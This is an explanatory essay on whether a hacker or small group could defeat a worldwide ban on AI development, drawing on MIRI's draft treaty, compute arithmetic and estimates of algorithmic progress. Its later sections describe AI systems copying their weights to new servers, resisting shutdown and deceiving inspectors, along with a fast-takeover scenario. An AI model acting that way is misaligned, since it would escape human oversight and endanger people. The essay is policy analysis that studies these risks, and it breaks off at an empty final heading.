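# Could a small actor's breakthrough defeat a worldwide ban on AI development?

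## What would a worldwide AI ban forbid, and who counts as a small actor?

A worldwide ban on AI development is a proposed international agreement that would forbid anyone to develop AI beyond a set limit. The people who propose one mostly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that losing control of it could cause human extinction.

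If superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters believe, the ban has to stop every project everywhere, including projects far smaller than the companies that build AI today. A treaty on ordinary weapons, by comparison, can survive a few violations. Small actors, such as a hacker, a few researchers or a clandestine laboratory, work without the resources of a state or a large company. They cannot outspend Google, but they might find a breakthrough, meaning a discovery that lets someone build dangerously capable AI with far less computing power than the ban's designers assumed. How much room they would have to look for one depends on what the ban would forbid and on what goes into an AI system.

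### What goes into an AI system

An AI developer needs chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. The chips do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Writers on AI policy use it as a unit of computing capacity, so hardware with the capacity of ten H100s counts as ten "H100-equivalents". The algorithms include the layout of the network, the procedure for correcting its errors and the method for splitting the work among thousands of chips. The data is largely text and code. The people choose the algorithms, prepare the data and fix whatever breaks.

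Training creates a model by feeding data through a network and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the output gets slightly better each time. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP; 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. Developers start with pre-training on a very large dataset, then adapt the result in post-training. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

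Chips and algorithms can partly substitute for each other, since a developer with a better algorithm needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. As Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a ban that only capped computing power would not freeze AI, because better data and algorithms would keep raising what people could build under the cap.

### The most detailed proposal

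The most complete design for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on its articles.

The United States and China would lead the ban, each with a veto on its governing council, because they are ahead in AI and no deal could work without them. But a pause by those two alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. An earlier version of the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty,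 with Annotations*, had the same training limits but put a UN-style agency with a fifteen-seat council in charge.

The central rule forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The drafters chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, though they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. The threshold is slightly below the compute used for models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The drafters did not expect models trained at the threshold to be dangerous with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted to leave some margin for later algorithmic improvements.

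Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal with permission. The developer would have to report the code, data and expected size in advance, get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only methods on an approved list. This would keep medium-sized models available for useful work. It would also let inspectors see how fast methods are improving despite the ban. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be a sign of forbidden research.

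A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using those models, but they think one could stop people from heavily upgrading them.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring at a declared site, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, it focuses on hardware because software is very hard to monitor, while AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of them, and TSMC depends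 on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

The choice of 16 chips rests mostly on arithmetic. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. If its owner gets half of the 8-bit speed in practice, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, each chip delivers roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, and 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10^16. Dividing the treaty's limits by that rate gives the time a 16-chip cluster would need to reach them.

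| Size of run | What the limit means | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, a run needs approval | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Cap on further training of older models | About 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Above this, no training at all | About 2 years |

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would exceed the limit, and nobody would do so by accident with a few old games consoles. A lower limit would catch more people and require governments to find smaller clusters, but Scher and colleagues think the limit might have to drop to eight H100s.

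The treaty's most contentious part restricts research. It would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training one model across many scattered machines, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and at that pace monitoring would eventually have to include ordinary home computers.

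The drafters say all the numbers are their best guesses. They believed the package would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025, but that delay would weaken it, and a year has passed since then.

### What the proposal leaves unwatched

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities, since models of that size have so far looked harmless, and could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at home or in an office. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the allowance equals about 50 to 160 home computers. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of anything bigger than a single H100, but the draft has no compulsory register of individual chips, because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once the large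 clusters are under monitoring.

Using existing models would also stay legal. The draft concentrates on training and says that policing inference would take more invasive measures. It leaves inference unrestricted because the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up research towards superintelligence. That judgement is the part of the proposal most likely to be out of date, because models have become much stronger since.

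Other activities would be illegal but very hard to detect. For example, a group could lawfully own exactly 16 H100s without inspectors present. According to the table above, it could pass the first limit in a week and the second in ten weeks, so only honesty and fear of punishment would keep it from breaking those two rules. Secretly passing the 10^24 limit would be harder, though still possible, because it would take two years.

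The group could also try to hide its growth. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Four flats with 16 chips each, training a single model over the internet, would break the rule, even though each flat would look legal on its own.

Some research needs hardly any hardware. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips. They are less sure about small efforts, because work on an alternative to today's methods "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". To detect such work, they propose interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, but all of these depend on somebody knowing where to look.

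### Four kinds of actor

Actors trying to evade a ban will fall into four rough groups. The hardware ranges below are illustrative. The costs are scaled up from the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 and exclude buildings, electricity and salaries.

| Actor | Technical staff | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | A home computer, at most 16 | A few thousand dollars, at most $500,000 |
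| Clandestine group | 2 to a few dozen | 16 to 100 | $500,000 to $3 million |
| Company | Hundreds to a few thousand | 1,000 to over 100,000 | $30 million to over $3 billion |
| State | Hundreds to thousands | 10,000 upwards | $300 million upwards |

A "small actor" is an individual or a clandestine group. This includes hackers, who might steal computing time instead of buying it. Under the proposal, though, every large cluster would be at a monitored site, so a hacker who used one would be running the job where inspectors could see it.

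The upper limit on the clandestine group's hardware is a guess based more on what the group could hide than on what it could afford. Three million dollars is not much for a rich eccentric or a criminal gang. Scher and colleagues judge that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but that one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Companies have the people and the chips, and they are the easiest to police because they have addresses, payrolls and staff who would mostly prefer to stay within the law. The DeepSeek-V3 paper has 199 authors, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors. These figures give some idea of how many people it currently takes to build a leading model.

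A state's position depends on whether it has signed the agreement. A signatory that cheats does not have to hide from its own police, but it does have to hide from foreign intelligence services, which could probably locate data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state outside the agreement can build openly but would have difficulty getting chips while the members refuse to sell them. If it does get them, it could move quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to Finke. When Scher and colleagues consider how their own agreement might fail, the two threats they name are states outside it and covert state-backed projects within it, rather than lone researchers.

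People may be harder to count than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A government could keep track of most of them. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to interview. Tracking people would therefore be much more effective if a breakthrough required someone from the small group than if it could come from anyone in the large one.

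### Where politics stands in December 2026

Calls for a ban have grown, but no government has adopted one. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States and pause the most advanced AI development until new federal rules were in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, it would apply in only one country. The heads of several leading AI companies had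 also asked for more government oversight, which President Trump resisted.

Governments have held international talks on AI and arranged for more. That same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed this but asked for practical solutions. A day later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, finished a summit in Washington without a binding AI agreement, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. They set up a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which sounds closer to a ban than it is, because the American term now covers AI of every kind. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S.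 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" instead.

This is an early step on MIRI's suggested route to a treaty. That route begins with joint promises not to use AI for things like attacks on critical infrastructure, along with domestic tracking of chips. Secure channels between senior officials come next, followed by negotiations over verifiable limits on training.

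## Why might a single breakthrough be enough to defeat the ban?

Suppose the talks go well, every government signs a treaty like MIRI's, and inspectors find all the large clusters. A sceptic could still say that a few clever people with a rack of chips will wreck the whole arrangement sooner or later. People usually make this objection in a sentence or two, but it contains four separate claims:

1. Enough hardware to build dangerous AI is within a small actor's reach.
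2. A small group can find the missing idea that makes this hardware sufficient.
3. Nobody notices in time to stop the group.
4. Nobody can undo the result.

The objection needs all of them. A developer with a brilliant idea still couldn't use it without enough hardware. Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would take, but suppose, for illustration, that training one with today's methods would need 10^27 FLOP. A discovery that cut this a hundredfold would still leave 10^25 FLOP, which would take a legal cluster of 16 H100s about 20 years. Finishing in ten weeks would require a ten-thousandfold reduction. Some people expect reductions that large or larger. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, thinks that a different kind of AI might need only one computer.

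If small groups can't find the breakthrough, they are limited to methods that the ban's designers already know about, and the serious opponents are states and companies. But the condition that a small group can find it is easier to meet than it sounds, because only the luckiest group in the world has to succeed, not a typical one.

The police can seize the chips if someone notices the training run before it finishes. If a breakthrough shortened that run from two years to a weekend, the authorities would have only a weekend to find it.

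The argument also requires that governments can't undo the result. If they can, a breakthrough is a frightening incident that leads to tighter rules, and the ban continues. This claim gets the least attention of the four, although a *single* breakthrough is enough only if it is true.

The claims also depend on each other. A better idea needs less hardware, which takes less time and leaves fewer traces, so a large enough discovery would make the claims about hardware and secrecy both true.

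### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The general argument is older than modern AI. According to the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell arguably made a version of it to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its most widely used form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

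Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bombs had needed only a battery, some metal and two panes of glass.

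Szilard could keep quiet, but other physicists would soon have the same idea. To persuade them to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he instead convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Hundreds of unemployed physicists would wonder what the government was afraid of, and some would work it out. A few would tell their friends to show off. Somebody who opposed the ban would publish the secret in protest, staff at the government laboratories would accidentally reveal details, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. A ban on the materials would also fail, because even if the government closed the glass factories, it couldn't collect every window pane.

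In reality, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no other group has ever had one. Treaties helped, but Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that there was a scarce material to control. In his terms, AI chips are like enriched uranium, and the fear is that a breakthrough would make controlling them as useless as controlling glass.

In its general form, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.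 By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In the first, they make one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, and most of the world's cities would probably survive even if several groups tried it. In the second, they make a germ that can kill billions after a single release, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Supporters of an AI ban think superintelligence is like the germ, so one success might be enough to defeat the ban.

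The comparison is imperfect because a germ like that is mainly dangerous in the hands of people who want mass death, while a superintelligence could also come from people who want to get rich or cure diseases and sincerely believe their system is safe. These optimists far outnumber would-be mass murderers, which makes the problem worse. But they are easier to deter, since someone who hopes to enjoy the money has something to lose by going to prison. Deterrence would still have to be nearly perfect if one project were enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from technologies like that germ by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether causing mass destruction with such a technology would take thousands of these people or just one.

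In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on stronger government as the remedy.

### Yudkowsky's "Moore's law of mad science"

In Bostrom's story, the bomb is either easy to build or it isn't, and that doesn't change. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of MIRI, raised the same worry but described destruction as getting easier over time. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. He called this Moore's law of mad science, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

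The joke directly follows Yudkowsky's serious argument that more computing power reduces the theoretical understanding needed to build an AI, but doesn't help anyone make it safe. Building an AI on a slow computer would require a very good understanding of intelligence, while someone with a fast enough computer could succeed by brute force and trial and error, without really knowing what they had made.

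The figure of one IQ point every eighteen months doesn't come from any measurement, and Yudkowsky doesn't treat it as a forecast. In a later dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he points out that even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum IQ. The law also describes a world without a ban. If inspectors tracked new AI chips and governments restricted research into better methods, both trends that lower the minimum would slow, though ordinary home computers would presumably keep getting faster.

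Yudkowsky was long pessimistic about bans. In the 2008 chapter he wrote that halting a technology tends to require an "impossible unanimous strategy", one that fails if even a single participant defects. He later told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. The institute he co-founded has now drafted such a law. The hardware has changed since 2008. The leading models now come from thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which are much easier to count than computers in general. A breakthrough of the kind that worries sceptics would bring back the situation Yudkowsky described.

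### Three routes from a discovery to a failed ban

Someone who finds a powerful new method could build the dangerous system, publish the method, or pass it to a state or company with more hardware. These options require very different things from that person.

| What the finder does | Hardware the finder needs | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the system | Enough to train and run it | The project stays hidden until nobody can stop the system |
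| Publishes the method | Enough to test the idea, at most | At least one reader has the hardware and is willing to use it |
| Passes the method on | Enough to convince the recipient | The recipient has the hardware, believes the finder and is willing to use it |

The hardest way for a small group to defeat the ban is to build the system alone, which is also the way most people imagine. The group has to come up with the idea, get the chips, fix everything that breaks during training, and avoid attention the whole time.

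Passing the method on solves the hardware problem but creates others. The finder has to approach somebody, who may not believe the story or may call the police, and a company inside the ban would have to risk its business. A state outside the ban is a more natural customer. It might also use spies to steal the method, which would help it most if it already had the factories. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union to test its first atomic bomb in 1949, although Bostrom notes that the Soviet programme would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

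Publishing a breakthrough requires the least of its finder, who can post a description anonymously in a few minutes, from anywhere. By the time anyone notices, the method is already public. The finder doesn't need chips, because other people who have them can use the method. Nor does the finder have to want to cause harm or break the ban, or even understand what the method makes possible. Bostrom imagines a respectable laboratory publishing a result in a journal and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The warning time in such a case might be hours or days.

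Publication also becomes more likely as more people discover the same method. If, for example, a hundred people discover it independently and each has a 2% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

However, publication is also the route with the least certain outcome, because governments can read the post too and respond. If the method still needs a thousand H100s, only people in countries outside the ban can use it openly, and everyone else would have to get past inspectors. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), a study by one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty, lists the obvious responses, which are to lower the limit on training runs and to monitor smaller clusters. Publication therefore starts a race between governments and the readers who want to use the method. It ends the ban immediately only if the method works on hardware that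 people already have at home.

### Would one success be decisive?

Once a method is published, nobody can make it secret again. Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are, and he rates new algorithms and new approaches to AI as "almost impossible" to reverse. He thinks rounding up chips that had already scattered around the world would be difficult, but less hopeless. But permanently losing secrecy doesn't necessarily mean permanently losing control. Controls on uranium still matter even though the physics of the atomic bomb is in any university library.

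Several things have to happen before a discovery can lead to disaster. Researchers usually test new methods on small models first, and some methods that look promising there stop helping at larger sizes, so the finder may have to scale up before the system is dangerous. The system also needs enough hardware to run on. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a legal cluster of 16 has room for only one copy of a model that size. One copy can work on many tasks at once, and a more efficient system could be smaller, but 16 H100s are a tiny fraction of the computing power that AI companies now use for research. A system that tried to improve itself on such a cluster would probably start slowly.

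Governments could use that time. Bostrom makes a similar point about dangerous technologies in general. He suggests that for several years after an invention, perhaps only specialists with particular equipment can use it. Screening that small group more closely could reduce the risk a good deal while governments prepare more lasting measures.

Yudkowsky would reply that the machine's speed sets the timescale, and the machine may be fast. In his 2008 chapter, he imagines a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, designs molecular machinery, gets the first parts from existing laboratories and controls its own manufacturing within about a week. He said this was only one method he had thought of, and that a smarter mind might find a better one. Under these assumptions, the first system to pass some threshold determines the outcome for everyone before any government can respond.

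In a less exotic scenario, an AI system would only need to copy itself. Barnett describes systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Some might spread widely without being able to do much harm, but a dangerous one could be extraordinarily hard to stop. He cites a report from RAND, an American think tank, on using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, or trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might not work, since some data centres are shielded.

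The ban would hinder such a system. Most of the chips that could run it well would be at monitored sites, so it would have to deceive the inspectors or run on scattered, much slower machines. Experience since 2008 is also some evidence against a sudden jump, because AI has improved over many generations of models, mostly by using more chips each time, and the leading systems have come from large projects. But that experience is with today's approach, so it is weaker evidence about the kind of breakthrough at issue here, a new approach that uses hardware far more efficiently.

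Even a successful police raid might not eliminate the model. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and a developer could have hidden another copy elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a government that destroyed a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to its rivals. A surviving copy might run on a few chips even if training had taken 10,000 or 100,000, so the authorities would have to monitor how people use small clusters, something MIRI's treaty deliberately avoids.

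Barnett also sets a low bar for calling a model "catastrophically dangerous". A model qualifies if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to develop one that does, or could be modified to do either. A good automated AI researcher would qualify without being a superintelligence. Even if it never escaped or attacked anyone, people could use copies of it to find further improvements, each of which would lower the hardware requirement again. If that continued until one consumer graphics card was enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks that controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible. Nobody knows how close that point is, or how to recognise it in advance.

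A single breakthrough would most plausibly defeat the ban by reducing the hardware needed for dangerous AI faster than governments can tighten their limits, even without a takeover in a week. That could happen, but it would usually take more than one discovery, unless the discovery were enormous.

### What a temporary ban would be worth

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considers a world in which any one AI could destroy everybody and nothing could protect them. He compares it to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later. If he is right, a ban that has to hold forever will fail. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that slowing down is futile if everyone just dies a few years later.

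MIRI's proposal aims to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. A ban that collapsed after 30 years would still have succeeded if researchers had solved the safety problem in year 25. Bostrom argues that the order of inventions can matter even if every invention is inevitable, because it is better to have the protection before the threat, or at least soon after it. He adds that even if disaster were certain, many people would prefer it to come after they and their families had lived out their lives.

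Delaying AI development is worth much less if nobody uses the time to prepare. A ban that also discouraged AI safety research, or convinced politicians that they had dealt with the problem, could leave the world no better prepared when it ended. The delay could even make the ban's eventual failure more abrupt. If chips kept improving while training was halted, a state that left the agreement after 20 years could immediately use a new method on far more powerful hardware than exists now. Tracking chip production would keep most of that hardware away from small actors, but it wouldn't help against a government that already had the chips in its own data centres.

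How long a ban would delay AI depends heavily on how fast methods improve while it is in force. Barnett thinks that without some restrictions on research, governments probably could not hold AI back for more than a few months.

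## How long before a small cluster is powerful enough?

With today's methods, a legal cluster of 16 H100s is far too slow to train a leading AI model. But better methods reduce the computation needed every year, and if that continues, a small cluster will eventually be enough. How soon depends on how far short the cluster falls now and how fast methods improve. The shortfall is easy to estimate, but nobody has established the rate of improvement, and published estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year.

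### The gap today

At the speed the treaty's drafters assumed, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a training run of that length unprecedented. A company that rented enough chips could finish the same run much sooner for around a million dollars.

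The largest training runs are far above the ceiling. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would take about 1,000 years on 16 H100s.

There may well be larger undisclosed runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use roughly ten times as much compute as Grok 4's. Runs of more than 10^26 FLOP are also becoming common. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that there will be around 30 by the start of 2027.

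For a home computer, suppose, purely for illustration, that a good gaming card has a fifth of an H100's capacity.

| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 6 × 10^21 | 160 years | 80,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 3 × 10^24 | 4 months | 160 years |

These times are too short for the small clusters, because they leave out memory. During training, the chips have to store the weights and the data used to update them, which typically takes around 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 16 terabytes, and 16 H100s have 1.3 terabytes in total. The group could train a smaller model on more text, or keep moving data to and from slower storage, but either would make the run less efficient.

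### The catch-up formula

Nobody would start a thousand-year training run. It makes more sense to wait until better methods have shortened it.

Suppose a run takes C operations with today's methods, a small actor can afford B operations, and better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years the run takes C / g^t operations. The small actor can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, which gives

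t = log(C / B) / log(g)

For 16 H100s running for a year, C / B is 5 × 10^26 divided by 5 × 10^23, or 1,000. If methods improve threefold a year, the wait is log(1,000) / log(3), or about 6.3 years. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the wait is 1.7 years. The training run then takes another year.

Because of the logarithms, a mistake about the gap matters much less than a mistake about the rate. A target ten times larger would add 2.1 years to the wait at a threefold annual rate, but only seven months at a sixtyfold rate.

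That is fortunate, because the right target is unknown. Grok 4 did not cause a global catastrophe, and a small actor who wanted a similar model would do better to download an open-weight one than to train it. For a ban, the relevant C is the compute needed to train a dangerous system with the methods available on the day the ban starts. It could be much more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the catch-up times below show when a small actor would reach an intermediate milestone, not when the ban would fail.

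A patient group could also choose how long to train. A longer run provides more operations, but to finish by the same date the group has to start earlier, with worse methods. The run length that gives the earliest finish is 1 / ln(g) years, which is about 11 months if methods improve threefold a year and three months if they improve sixtyfold. Fast progress would therefore shorten both the wait and the run, leaving inspectors less time to notice the training.

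### How fast do methods improve?

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting the next piece of text in two long-established collections, one drawn from Wikipedia and the other called the Penn Treebank. For each model they also needed the publication date, the number of weights (N) and the amount of training text (D).

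They then fitted a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error falls as models grow. In simplified form it is

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants (this B has nothing to do with the small actor's budget). To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with time. A billion weights in a 2023 model might count for as much as several billion in a 2015 model, for example. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective N and effective D add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

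"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested about 90 versions of its equation and found that the compute needed for a given score had halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Most people round it to threefold, and the treaty's drafters relied on it when they wrote that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year.

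The estimate leaves out post-training, which has produced much of the progress since 2023, for example by teaching models to reason at length before answering.

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling.

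The lines' estimates of improvement varied widely, from about twofold a year for one score to nearly 30,000-fold for another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the better-supported lines was almost 60-fold, equivalent to a doubling every two months. Scher's own overall estimate is a more cautious 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high figures easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23. On 16 H100s, that would cut training from seven and a half years to four and a half months. A critic who considered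 the method unreliable still forecast a similar drop, to 3 × 10^23.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, reviews all this work, including the 2024 paper on which Ho was first author. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho adds that the answer might vary from day to day.

Two estimates at the low end leave out much of what Scher counted. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead of collecting old results. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different combinations of the two, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better recipes and text together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, with text contributing more. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature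 of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, counted only improvements to the core learning algorithm and guessed that they had raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He stresses that he is not an expert on training language models.

The catch-up formula converts these rates into waiting times. In each case, the target is a training run the size of Grok 4's, and the small actor trains for one year after the wait.

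| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Wait for 16 H100s | Wait for one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm | 1.3× | 26 years | 43 years |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models | 1.57× | 15 years | 25 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 3× | 6.3 years | 10 years |
| Ho, best guess | All training | 10× | 3 years | 4.9 years |
| Scher, best guess | Catching up with existing models | 20× | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
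| Scher, high figure | Catching up with existing models | 60× | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly followers can match something that already exists. Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know the goal is possible and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model.

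Training a small model on the output of a larger one, called distillation, can take very little compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the original training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold improvement in method. A group that can download the larger model does save that compute, but distillation mostly helps it reach a level that somebody else's model has already reached.

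The data is also thin. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and a trend line through two or three models can have almost any slope. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that is a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Critics of Scher's analysis suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for what they could do, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the high figure fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

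Some other weaknesses are harder to fix. Developers increasingly tune models for the popular benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which offsets part of their apparent saving in training compute. Scher thinks this matters little because a single task usually needs little compute. That may be right for a criminal who wants a few pieces of malicious code, but the extra compute would matter to a group that wanted to run thousands of automated researchers on 16 chips.

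The lower estimates have problems too. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than they calculated. When researchers reran the analysis on updated data, the central estimate stayed at threefold, but the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

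Ho's tenfold figure looks like a reasonable guess for the recent past, when thousands of researchers were competing with almost unlimited money. If it held, a legal cluster would be powerful enough in three years. It is much less clear whether a similar figure would apply to a small group under a ban.

### Carlsmith's figures

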